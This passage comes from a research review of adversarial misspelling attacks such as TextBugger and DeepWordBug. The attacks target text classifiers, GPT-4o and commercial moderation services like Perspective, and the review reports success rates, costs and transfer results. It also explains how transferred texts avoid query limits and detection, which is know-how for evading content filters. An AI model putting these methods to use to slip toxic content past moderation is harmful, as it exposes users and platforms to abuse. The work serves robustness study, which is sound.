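For TextBugger, the most useful figures come from a study of a defence, which also attacked ordinary undefended models. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, trained thirteen models on SST-2 and attacked each with TextAttack's TextBugger at its default settings, using the full test set of 1,821 texts. The attack searched for misspellings against each model separately. Nine of the results:

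| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 92.1% | 30.4% | 67.0% |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 93.1% | 31.6% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 124 million | 94.8% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 95.2% | 41.9% | 56.0% |
| DeBERTa-base | 184 million | 95.5% | 42.1% | 56.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 96.5% | 48.2% | 50.1% |
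| OPT-base | 125 million | 92.5% | 28.5% | 69.2% |
| OPT-large | 331 million | 93.3% | 30.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | 93.5% | 34.7% | 62.9% |

DeBERTa is a later model based on BERT. OPT and Qwen2.5 are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token, as large language models do. Wang and colleagues used small versions and trained them as ordinary classifiers instead of giving them instructions.

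The thirteen models include six pairs that differ mainly in size. In every pair, the larger model had roughly two and a half to three times as many parameters and was harder to fool, by 1 to 9 points. But TextBugger fooled Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest model and one of the newest, more often than it fooled either version of DeBERTa.

The task made a bigger difference than the model. Across the thirteen models on SST-2, the success rate ranged from 50% to 69%. For BERT-base alone, it ranged from 35% to 96% across six tasks:

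| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (is a sentence subjective or objective?) | 97.4% | 63.2% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 92.3% | 36.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.1% | 30.4% |
| SICK (does one sentence imply another?) | 86.9% | 26.4% |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6% | 24.9% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 84.4% | 3.3% |

Misspellings may reduce accuracy on MRPC so much because a model can treat any difference between the two sentences as a difference in meaning. If a name is misspelled in only one sentence, the model may treat the two spellings as different people. The MRPC and SNLI results together suggest that misspellings are especially harmful when a model has to match words across two texts.

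These figures reflect more than misspellings, because TextAttack's version of TextBugger also tries near-synonyms, taken from word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. It leaves out the original's sentence step and ranks all the words of the text together, replacing each with the unknown token instead of deleting it. Its similarity threshold of 0.8 refers to the angle between the sentence vectors, which on the usual definition equals a cosine of about 0.81, almost the same limit as in Li and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, success rate and queries, but not the share of words changed, so we can't tell whether the attack also had to alter more of the text against the harder models.

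TextBugger needed only about 41 queries per text against BERT-base on SST-2 and 49 against DeBERTa-large. TextFooler needed 87 against BERT-base but was the stronger attack, cutting the model's accuracy to 6.3%. TextBugger's success rates can't be compared with DeepWordBug's in Morris and colleagues' table, because DeepWordBug has no similarity threshold and its edit-distance limit of 30 barely restricts changes to a twenty-word sentence.

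### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can act as a classifier if a prompt tells it to choose between labels. Early robustness tests, such as PromptBench (2023, later renamed PromptRobust), often altered this prompt instead of the text to be classified. Sperduti and Moreo list both PromptBench and AdvGLUE among the benchmarks that use TextBugger to generate misspellings. But misspelling the instruction tests whether the model still understands its task, and the models of 2023 are now out of date.

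How the attacker chose the misspellings matters most here. He can optimise them against the large model itself, as Wang and colleagues did with their small models, which shows how badly the model fails when someone looks for its weak points. Or he can optimise them against a smaller model and then send the finished texts to the large one. This measures transferability, the tendency of a text altered to fool one model to fool another. If the large model still classifies these texts correctly, that may only be because the misspelled words were not the ones it relies on.

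The clearest recent result is of the second kind. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked models which of two long answers to a question people had preferred. They first used TextAttack to run DeepWordBug against a version of ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model that can read long texts. The model was right about 65% of the time before the attack. DeepWordBug changed its choice on 25% of the test questions, and TextFooler did so on 15.6%. They then gave the altered answers to GPT-4o.

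GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69.4% to about 62% on DeepWordBug's texts, a relative drop of 10.67%, and to about 68% on TextFooler's, a relative drop of 2.64%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so GPT-4o lost nearly two fifths of its margin over guessing on DeepWordBug's texts.

Jahan and colleagues conclude that advanced language models are more vulnerable to misspellings than to synonyms. Their result suggests this, but the task makes it hard to interpret. A judge may reasonably mark an answer down for being full of typos, and people didn't judge the answers again after the misspellings were added. In the original data, grammar had almost no influence on which answer people preferred, but those answers didn't contain deliberate misspellings. The study also didn't test random misspellings, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o failed because the words important to ModernBERT were also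 important to it, or because any misspellings would have had the same effect.

Cost is an obvious reason to use a smaller model for the search. Suppose two answers together contain 400 words and each query takes 600 tokens. Ranking the words takes about 400 queries, or 240,000 tokens. At the price Jahan and colleagues quote for GPT-4o, $5 per million input tokens, ranking alone would cost $1.20 per question, or about $1,700 for their 1,416 test questions. Short texts are much cheaper. Sperduti and Moreo think the cost of experiments explains why so few new methods against misspellings have appeared since large language models became dominant.

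The other obstacle is getting a useful score. Many services that use a language model return only a label, so an attacker might want a substitute that returns probabilities. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) used such a substitute, which the attacks could query without limit. Even when a large model returns probabilities, they may not help much. When Jahan and colleagues used Llama-4 to pick out suitable questions, it gave 78% of its test answers with a log-probability of 0, or a reported probability of 1. If removing a word leaves that probability at 1, the attacker learns nothing about the word's importance. A large model could therefore resist a score-based attack partly because it is overconfident, and not because it recognizes the misspelled words.

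Moderation models are another test, since some are now built on large language models, as OpenAI's omni-moderation model is on GPT-4o. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study that used DeepWordBug and TextBugger, among other attacks, on hate speech detectors. They found omni-moderation slightly more robust than OpenAI's older text-moderation model. The improvement would probably be larger if the newer model could simply read through misspellings. But GPT-5-mini labelled nearly all of the new texts and disagreed with people on 12.4% of a sample of 900, so small differences between detectors may not be reliable.

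### Has scale absorbed the misspellings?

Large models are arguably less vulnerable to misspellings, because they have seen many typos in web text, use context better than an LSTM, and can often name the word the writer meant. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with six pairs of models, the larger models also did modestly better.

Other results count against this. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) reports that simple character edits, such as random deletions, swaps and split words, easily misled large language models on classification tasks, even though web training text should have contained such errors. The edits resemble DeepWordBug's, but the study covers languages with less training text, so models might handle them better in English. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) cites a finding that a single character edit per question lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's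 accuracy on school math problems by 5%. That loss is small, and solving math problems is a different task from classifying text.

The two views partly concern different typos. A model that has learned from many typos should handle a typical one well, and none of these results rules that out, but an attack searches for the exceptions. TextBugger has changed at least half of the labels on SST-2 for every model of up to half a billion parameters that researchers have let it search against. Pruthi and colleagues had already found that one well-chosen edit per text could seriously harm BERT's performance. I would not extend the TextBugger figure to models hundreds of times larger, because the results show no steady trend with size to extrapolate. But the texts carried over to GPT-4o don't show that the problem has gone away either, and they did some damage without any search against GPT-4o.

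## Reported success against commercial sentiment and toxicity services

Researchers have also tried misspellings on companies' paid and public services, whose models outsiders could not inspect. The best-known target is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

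### Nine phrases on a demonstration page

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting sample phrases from Perspective's website. They misspelled or broke up the insulting words by hand and entered the altered phrases in the website's demonstration page on 24 February 2017. The average toxicity score fell from 85% for the original phrases, which all scored at least 79%, to 14% for the altered ones, which scored 20% or less.

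The nine phrases prove that small edits could defeat Perspective in early 2017, but they can't be used to estimate how often such edits would succeed, because Hosseini and colleagues chose them to show a variety of toxic words and errors. They describe an attacker who keeps trying edits until the score drops, but they don't report how many attempts each phrase took or whether the attack ever failed.

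Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that Perspective gave most random strings and misspelled words the same score, 34%, as one would expect of a word-level model. But they found the system somewhat robust to toxic words that they misspelled at random, which is harder to explain if the model is strictly word-level. Perhaps its vocabulary came from online comments and included the more common misspellings.

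Another of their tests helps explain why the edits worked so well. When they added "not" to the same nine phrases, so that each denied the insult, the average score fell only from 85% to 76%. The score evidently depended more on whether a phrase contained an insulting word than on what the phrase meant. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, cite a similar finding by Gröndahl and colleagues, who raised the score of "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82 by adding a swear word.

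Perspective returns a score, and each customer chooses the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the score against a set of texts of which half were toxic, a mix unlike any real comment section, so the score doesn't measure how many people would object to a comment. A fall from 85% to 14% crosses any threshold that a website is likely to use, but a fall from 60% to 45% could get a comment past one website's filter and still leave it flagged on another that uses a threshold of 30%.

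### TextBugger's results on fifteen systems

Li and colleagues used an automatic attack, TextBugger, and far more texts. They tested it on ten sentiment systems with film reviews from IMDB and MR, and on five toxicity systems with Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition. They also ran DeepWordBug on the same systems, set to alter 10% of the words in each text.

In the tables below, each TextBugger cell gives the success rate, the average time per text in seconds and the share of words changed. The DeepWordBug cells omit the last figure because it is always 10%. These are the results for the long IMDB reviews:

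| System | Accuracy before | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1%, 33 s, 1.9% | 43.6%, 267 s |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1%, 99 s, 8.6% | 34.5%, 691 s |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100%, 23 s, 5.7% | 56.3%, 182 s |
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 100%, 4.6 s, 1.2% | 68.1%, 44 s |
| fastText | 86.7% | 85.4%, 0.03 s, 5.0% | 67.0%, 0.14 s |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0%, 129 s, 2.2% | 79.6%, 813 s |
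| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3%, 134 s, 4.1% | 9.5%, 889 s |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0%, 45 s, 1.4% | 63.8%, 674 s |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2%, 59 s, 8.9% | 57.3%, 303 s |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7%, 117 s, 6.1% | 31.1%, 586 s |

On the short MR reviews, the same systems gave these results:

| System | Accuracy before | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 76.7% | 86.9%, 14 s, 3.8% | 67.3%, 35 s |
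| IBM Watson | 84.0% | 98.8%, 44 s, 4.6% | 70.8%, 150 s |
| Microsoft Azure | 67.5% | 96.8%, 12 s, 4.2% | 71.3%, 44 s |
| Amazon Comprehend | 73.9% | 95.7%, 3.3 s, 4.8% | 69.1%, 40 s |
| fastText | 89.5% | 65.5%, 0.01 s, 3.9% | 37.0%, 0.02 s |
| ParallelDots | 54.5% | 91.7%, 71 s, 4.2% | 76.6%, 151 s |
| TheySay | 72.3% | 90.2%, 30 s, 3.1% | 56.3%, 70 s |
| Aylien | 65.3% | 94.1%, 14 s, 3.5% | 65.2%, 84 s |
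| TextProcessing | 77.6% | 87.0%, 12 s, 5.7% | 38.1%, 59 s |
| Mashape | 72.0% | 94.8%, 18 s, 5.1% | 73.6%, 114 s |

And for toxicity, on the Kaggle comments:

| System | Accuracy before | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 60.1%, 103 s, 5.6% | 33.5%, 400 s |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 61.8%, 22 s, 7.0% | 9.1%, 75 s |
| fastText | 84.3% | 58.2%, 0.03 s, 5.7% | 31.8%, 0.05 s |
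| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 82.1%, 23 s, 4.0% | 79.3%, 149 s |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 68.4%, 37 s, 32.0% | 53.1%, 229 s |

TextBugger's success rate averages 89% on IMDB, 90% on MR and 66% on the toxic comments. DeepWordBug averages 51%, 63% and 41% on the same datasets. These results are for systems without a separate spelling checker. Success rates fell when Li and colleagues added one to some of the systems.

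Twelve of the fifteen were ready-made commercial services, nine for sentiment and three for toxicity (Perspective, ParallelDots and Aylien). Of the other three, the fastText sentiment classifier was a downloadable model that Facebook had trained on Amazon reviews, which is why it responded in hundredths of a second. Li and colleagues trained the other two, the fastText and IBM toxicity classifiers, on 80% of the Kaggle comments. IBM hosted its classifier, but that classifier's robustness depended partly on their training data.

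### How fair the comparison with DeepWordBug is

TextBugger had the higher success rate in all 25 comparisons. The gap ranged from 3 points (ParallelDots on toxic comments) to 85 points (TheySay on IMDB).

The fixed 10% limit affected DeepWordBug differently on long and short texts. An average IMDB review has 216 words, so DeepWordBug could alter about 22 of them. That is somewhat fewer than the thirty edits Gao and colleagues allowed in their own experiments, but more than the 3 to 19 words that TextBugger altered on average. In an average MR review of 32 words, DeepWordBug could alter only about three, whereas a limit of thirty edits would have covered nearly the whole text. It was therefore much more restricted on MR than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. TextBugger had no fixed limit and could keep altering a difficult text until the semantic similarity fell too far.

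Even so, the limit can't explain the whole difference. Against Amazon's service, TextBugger altered about three words per IMDB review (1.2%) and succeeded every time, so failed attacks can't have distorted its average. DeepWordBug altered about 22 words and succeeded 68.1% of the time. TextBugger must have picked better words or better edits, and better edits are the likelier reason because it compares several edits for each word.

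The result for TheySay is hard to explain. DeepWordBug succeeded on 56.3% of the short MR reviews, altering about three words in each, but on only 9.5% of the long reviews, altering about 22. Some drop is expected because long reviews contain more words that support the label, but TextBugger changed the label of 94.3% of long reviews by altering only about nine words in each. TheySay may have handled most ordinary typos and failed on a few particular changes, which only an attack that compares bugs would find. That doesn't explain why DeepWordBug did better on the short reviews.

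The times also favour TextBugger, but they depend on more than the attacks themselves. DeepWordBug took 400 seconds per comment against Perspective. The comments average 55 words, so ranking the words and checking the result would take about 57 queries with Replace-1 and 111 with the Combined Score, or roughly 4 to 7 seconds per query. Hartmann and colleagues give Perspective's response time as 100 milliseconds, so most of the 400 seconds must have gone on rate limits, network delays or the program that ran the attack. Readers can use the times to compare two attacks on the same service, but not to judge whether one service was harder to attack than another.

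### Two doubtful figures

Li and colleagues report that the attack altered 32.0% of the words in tests against Aylien's toxicity service, while their other 24 figures range from 1.2% to 8.9%. If the 32.0% figure is correct, the attack altered about 18 of the 55 words in an average comment, which is hardly a small change.

The times suggest a misprint. At four bugs per word, altering 18 words takes about 70 queries just to test the bugs. But TextBugger took only 37 seconds per comment, while DeepWordBug took 229 seconds for 57 to 111 queries. At that pace, TextBugger could make only 9 to 18 queries in 37 seconds. A figure of 3.2% would fit better, but this is a guess.

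The other discrepancy is in the MR result for Azure. Li and colleagues write in the text that TextBugger changed 7% of the words, but they list 4.2% in their table. In a 32-word review, those percentages amount to about two words and slightly more than one, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. The IMDB figures are the same in the paper and in a conference poster by Li and colleagues.

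### What the success rates leave out

Some services classified texts poorly even before they were attacked. Both collections of film reviews contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so guessing would be right half the time. ParallelDots correctly classified 63.5% of the IMDB reviews and 54.5% of the MR reviews. It isn't surprising that a small change alters verdicts that are close to guesses, so the 91.7% success rate on MR is weak evidence of how misspellings affect a working classifier.

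Low accuracy before the attack doesn't explain the high success rates in general, however. IBM Watson and Azure had the highest accuracy on IMDB, 89.6% each, yet TextBugger succeeded on 97.1% of the reviews against Watson and 100% against Azure. It succeeded much less often against Google's service and Mashape, which were about as accurate.

Li and colleagues don't state whether the success rates include texts that a service misclassified before the attack. DeepWordBug's lowest rates suggest that they don't. TheySay misclassified 14% of the IMDB reviews without any attack, but DeepWordBug's success rate against it was 9.5%, which would probably have been higher if those errors had counted as successes. Similarly, IBM's toxicity classifier misclassified 14.7% of the comments without any attack, and DeepWordBug's success rate against it was 9.1%.

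TextBugger also leaves it unclear how neutral results were counted. For Google and IBM, it used a scale from −1 to 1, with scores below zero negative and scores above zero positive. For Azure, the threshold was 0.5. But ParallelDots also had a "neutral" class. If a change from negative to neutral counted as a success there, the attack had an easier task than on a service with only two classes.

The attack seems to have worked mostly in one direction. Li and colleagues describe turning negative reviews into positive ones and toxic comments into harmless ones, and report that scores moved in those directions overall. This direction is the one that matters for moderation, because few people would try to get their own harmless comments blocked. For sentiment, the reverse is just as useful to an attacker who wants a competitor's good reviews to count as bad. Gao and colleagues found that DeepWordBug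 affected one class much more than the other, so the success rates for negative reviews may not apply to positive ones.

Li and colleagues also don't report how many texts they sent to each service. They can't have attacked all 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set, because DeepWordBug took 889 seconds per review on TheySay and would have needed about 257 days. The number matters for the two scores of 100%, because a sample can't establish that an attack always succeeds. If they attacked 100 reviews and succeeded every time, the true success rate could be as low as about 97%, though that would still be very high.

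The TextBugger paper examined the effect of text length on three of the services, Google, IBM and Azure, and concluded that it made little difference to the success rate, though the attack shifted Google's and IBM's scores less on longer texts. Comparing the two review collections suggests that length might matter more. The success rate on Google's service was 86.9% for the short reviews and 70.1% for the long ones, and on Mashape's it was 94.8% and 65.7%. But the collections also differ in style, and for fastText the success rate was higher on the long reviews.

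### The test on Perspective

Perspective had by far the highest accuracy in the tables, 98.7%, probably partly because of the choice of texts. The Kaggle competition was Jigsaw's own, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that data sets labelled for toxicity usually follow the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data. Some of the test comments may have been in that data. If so, Perspective would have classified them with unusually high confidence, and the attack's 60.1% success rate could be too low for comments that weren't in it.

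Li and colleagues also removed comments with many repeated characters. This makes the experiment cleaner, but real commenters write that way, so the test comments contained fewer odd spellings than a moderation service normally receives.

The success rate also depends on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. Li and colleagues treated a toxicity score of 22% as a 78% score for "non-toxic", which puts the boundary between the classes at 50%. A website that flagged comments at a lower score would have caught some of the altered ones, but would also have flagged more harmless comments.

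By the same standard, Hosseini and colleagues succeeded with all nine of their phrases. TextBugger's 60.1% is the better estimate because it comes from a data set and includes the failures. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Jigsaw may have changed the model between the two tests and the nine phrases were short, most with only one or two toxic words.

### Texts altered to fool other models

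An attacker can also avoid querying the service while searching for misspellings. Li and colleagues trained three models of their own on each collection of texts: a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word or feature, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. They ran the white-box version of TextBugger on these models and sent the altered texts to the services. The success rates for six of the services were as follows, with the result of attacking the service directly for comparison:

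| Texts and service | Direct attack | From logistic regression | From CNN | From LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Google | 70.1% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 27.4% |
| IMDB, Azure | 100% | 24.8% | 31.4% | 26.7% |
| IMDB, Amazon | 100% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| MR, Google | 86.9% | 31.3% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| MR, Azure | 96.8% | 39.5% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
| MR, Amazon | 95.7% | 29.8% | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| Kaggle, Perspective | 60.1% | 38.1% | 26.4% | 23.1% |
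| Kaggle, Aylien | 68.4% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 31.4% |
| Kaggle, ParallelDots | 82.1% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 28.1% |

The average, including the systems not listed here, was 23% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Li and colleagues call this a moderate degree of transferability and give the 39.5% from logistic regression to Azure as an example, but that is the highest of their thirty sentiment figures.

Altered toxic comments probably transfer better because any toxicity classifier will rely heavily on the swear words in a comment, whereas two sentiment models may use different parts of a review. No single model was the best source of altered texts. Those made to fool logistic regression transferred worst to every service on IMDB, but best to almost every service on MR.

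A rate of 39.5% would be much less impressive if it included reviews that Azure already got wrong before any attack, which made up 32.5% of the MR reviews. The count probably leaves out most or all of these, because Azure misclassified only 17.7% of the texts altered to fool the LSTM. Selection could also explain part of the difference, if the texts that Li and colleagues' own models classified correctly were easier than average.

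The figures for IBM Watson on IMDB, which the table omits, may contain a copying error. Texts altered to fool the logistic regression succeeded against IBM 14.5% of the time, and those altered to fool the CNN succeeded 21.2% of the time. Li and colleagues report the same two figures for their own LSTM in the neighbouring column of their results.

Transfer matters because it gets around query limits. A direct attack needs dozens of answers from the service for each text, but a transferred text needs only one submission, which doesn't look like an attack in progress. An attacker could also submit several versions of a text. For Perspective, sending all three versions of each comment would have worked for between 38% and 88% of the comments, depending on how much the three sets of successes overlapped, which Li and colleagues don't report.

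Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. The researchers published no follow-up tests, so it isn't known whether the companies fixed them.

### Perspective after the TextBugger tests

Jigsaw has since developed a model that should cope better with misspellings. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a byte-level model without a fixed vocabulary, and they name misspellings and deliberate obfuscation among the reasons for building it. At each position *i* in the text, the model considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. Each block has a vector X_b,i, where *b* is the length of the block, and the model computes how much weight P_b,i to give it:

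X̂_i = P_1,i · X_1,i + P_2,i · X_2,i + P_3,i · X_3,i + P_4,i · X_4,i

The four weights add up to 1. The model learns how to set them, and therefore how to group letters, during training. A misspelling changes the vectors near the altered letter and leaves those further away mostly unchanged.

Lees and colleagues tested the new model on obfuscated English comments. They listed readable substitutes for every letter, then replaced each letter in the comments with a probability that they varied from 0% to 50%. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On unaltered text, the new model, the existing Perspective service and two other models performed about equally well. At every other level, the new model did best, but all four did worse as the share of altered letters rose. After further training on comments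 with 30% of the letters altered, the new model's AUC recovered completely, to 86.0%.

This test alters far more words than TextBugger did. If each letter has a 30% chance of being replaced, only about 12% of six-letter words survive intact (0.7⁶), while TextBugger altered 5.6% of the words on Perspective. But Lees and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging changes, and they obfuscated harmless comments along with toxic ones. If obfuscation lowers all scores by the same amount, the toxic comments still rank above the harmless ones and the AUC stays the same, although many toxic comments may have fallen below a website's threshold. The test is therefore good evidence that the new model handles odd spellings better than the old one, but its results can't be converted into a success rate to compare with 60.1%.

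It is also unclear when, or whether, the new model began to score English comments. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. Lees and colleagues state that the launch did not affect the languages Perspective already supported, including English, and that they planned to move those to the new model over time. Jigsaw had little reason to switch English quickly, because in their tests on English comments from Perspective's own traffic, the AUC was 97.7% for the new model and 97.4% for the existing service.

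Piedras and colleagues describe the new model as the one in use, and tested Perspective with 250 English sentences they had written. The sentences contain no deliberate misspellings and test whether the service recognises hostile meaning in polite words, such as sarcasm or blackmail. It mostly failed to, but for most of the sentences this was by design, because Piedras and colleagues kept only hostile examples that Perspective scored below 0.5. They also included 18 harmless sentences with swear words, and Perspective rated every one of them toxic. Whichever model was in use, single words still strongly influenced its score, the weakness that Hosseini and colleagues had found with "not".

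Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change or letting users choose an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Pozzobon and colleagues, who resubmitted a well-known set of prompts, unchanged, to the service after some time. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. If researchers compared a misspelled comment's new score with the original comment's score from an earlier year, an attack could therefore appear to succeed even if the misspelling had no effect. A valid repeat of the TextBugger test would have to score the original comments again.

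According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and then close. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets so researchers can continue to study the service. These scores can't replace the service in an attack, which requires scores for newly altered texts.

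### Later audits of moderation services

Google and Amazon, whose sentiment services were among those TextBugger was tested on, also sell moderation through the same product lines. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited the moderation functions of Amazon Comprehend and Google's Natural Language service in 2024, together with Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. Google's and Amazon's products were therefore still on the market six years after the TextBugger paper. The audit doesn't show whether their sentiment models had changed, and it doesn't cover IBM, ParallelDots, TheySay, Aylien, TextProcessing or Mashape.

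Hartmann and colleagues used more than five million queries, far more than either of the attacks on Perspective, but they didn't test misspellings. In their perturbation experiment, they replaced one group of people with another and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, to test whether the score depended on who was mentioned. They also used SHAP to measure how much each word contributed to a score, and found that the services often relied on the names of groups.

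Its results for unaltered texts are still useful for judging an attack. On a collection of long, explicitly hateful or harmless comments, the five services made these errors:

| Service | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% |

Google's service missed almost nothing because it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Such a service would probably do well in a test like TextBugger's, since it might still flag a toxic comment after a swear word was altered. A low attack success rate is therefore a good sign only if the service also lets harmless comments through. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in another collection, where the hatred is implicit and mostly avoids slurs, so people can sometimes get past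 a filter without misspelling anything.

The audit also lists prices, which are a weak barrier to an attack. Amazon charged $0.0001 per 100 characters and Google $0.0005. Attacking a 1,200-character film review with 125 queries, each containing the whole review, would cost 15 cents at Amazon and 75 cents at Google. OpenAI's service and Perspective were free, though Perspective allowed only one query per second.

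The most recent audit, *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), tested the image moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google with simple transformations that required no knowledge of the models. It concluded that customers should not rely on such services as their only defence. This agrees with the older results for text, but an image model has no vocabulary or tokeniser, so the finding doesn't help to estimate the effect of a misspelling.

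Becker and colleagues' work on hate speech detectors is closer because it includes misspelling attacks, but the OpenAI moderation models it compared were not among TextBugger's original targets. None of these studies repeats the original tests with the same services, texts and attack settings. The success rates for Amazon, Azure, Google and the rest therefore describe the models those companies were running in 2018 or earlier, and no later figure here confirms or replaces them.

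## How readable the altered texts stayed

A claim that an altered text is still "readable" can mean that a person still gives it the original label, that the person doesn't notice the edits, or that the text looks like something people write. One text can pass on one count and fail on another:

| Original | Altered | Label kept? | Edit visible? | Looks natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is boring. | The plot is boirng. | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a typo |
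| The plot is boring. | The plot is borxng. | Yes | Yes | Not very |
| The film is bad. | The film is rad. | No | No | Yes |

Researchers get clearer answers if they ask people about an altered text's label separately from how visible the changes are and how natural the text sounds. The label determines whether the classifier has made a mistake, while visibility and naturalness affect whether anyone becomes suspicious. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), a study of attacks that replace whole words, had some workers rate each review's sentiment and others rate its naturalness, both from 1 to 5, so that judging a review's naturalness couldn't affect a worker's rating of its sentiment.

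### TextBugger's four measures

Li and colleagues measured how far each altered text had moved from the original in four ways. Edit distance and the Jaccard similarity coefficient compare the texts as written. The Jaccard coefficient takes the set of words in each text, A and B, and divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

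Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. Take the sentence "The ending is weak", which has four different words, and change only the last one:

| Last word | Edit distance | Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| wek | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| we ak | 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| feeble | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| great | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Neither edit distance nor the Jaccard coefficient measures whether the meaning survives. Replacing "weak" with "great" reverses the review's verdict, yet "great" is closer to "weak" in edit distance than "feeble" is, and both replacements give the same Jaccard coefficient. The inserted space gets the worst Jaccard score because it turns one word into two new ones, although a reader can easily undo it. The coefficient also depends heavily on the length of the text. In a review with 140 different words, misspelling one that occurs only once gives a coefficient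 of 139/141, or about 0.99.

Euclidean distance and semantic similarity compare vectors. For two vectors p and q with n entries each, the Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

d(p, q) = √((p_1 − q_1)² + … + (p_n − q_n)²)

Li and colleagues calculate the distance "in the word vector space" but don't explain how they turn a whole text into one vector. Their own models gave random values to words missing from GloVe. If they used the same vectors here, the distance depends partly on those random values.

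Semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between two sentence-encoder vectors:

S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ · ‖q‖)

The encoder was the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model trained on several language tasks. The similarity score computed with it is the only one of the four measures that the attack uses, and the attack stops when the score reaches a limit of 0.8.

By these measures TextBugger changed the texts little. In the white-box attacks on film reviews, almost 80% of the altered texts were within an edit distance of 25 of the originals for two of the three models, and almost 90% had a semantic similarity of at least 0.9. For toxic comments, almost 80% were within an edit distance of 20. The comments are much shorter than the reviews, so 20 edits are nearly 7% of the characters in an average comment of 55 words, while 25 edits are about 2% of the characters in an average film review.

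*Poster*, a two-page summary of TextBugger by Li, Ji and colleagues, also compares the attack with DeepWordBug on film reviews and reports that TextBugger's texts stayed closer to the originals. The set-up favoured TextBugger, because DeepWordBug again had to alter a fixed 10% of the words.

### Sentence similarity when the words are misspelled

Using a sentence encoder to check a misspelling attack is a little circular. The attack works because neural text models handle misspelled words badly, and the encoder is also a neural text model, so it may have the same weakness. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, argue that encoder similarity suits attacks that replace words or sentences but not attacks that change characters. Encoders learn mostly from correctly spelled text, which does not include altered words such as "mor0ns".

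The similarity score can understate or overstate how readable a text remains. A reader recognises "boirng" as "boring" at once, but if the encoder can't match the two, the negative word is lost from its representation of the text and the score comes out too low. In a long review, one damaged word hardly changes the vector, so the score stays high even if no reader could work out the word.

When TextBugger attacked IBM's and Microsoft's services, it altered more words in longer texts, but the texts' similarity to the originals did not fall. Li and colleagues reasonably explain that longer texts contain more information and that the altered words remain a small share of it. A similarity limit of 0.8 therefore restricts an attack on a one-line comment much more than an attack on a long review. A similarity of 0.97 shows mainly that the attack left nearly all the words alone, and a person may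 still be unable to read the altered ones.

Encoder scores seem to work better when an attack replaces whole words. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) compared three attacks, including the synonym attack TextFooler, and found the scores consistent with people's ratings of similarity. That finding doesn't carry over to misspellings, which, unlike synonyms, aren't words the encoder has learned.

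### What readers made of TextBugger's texts

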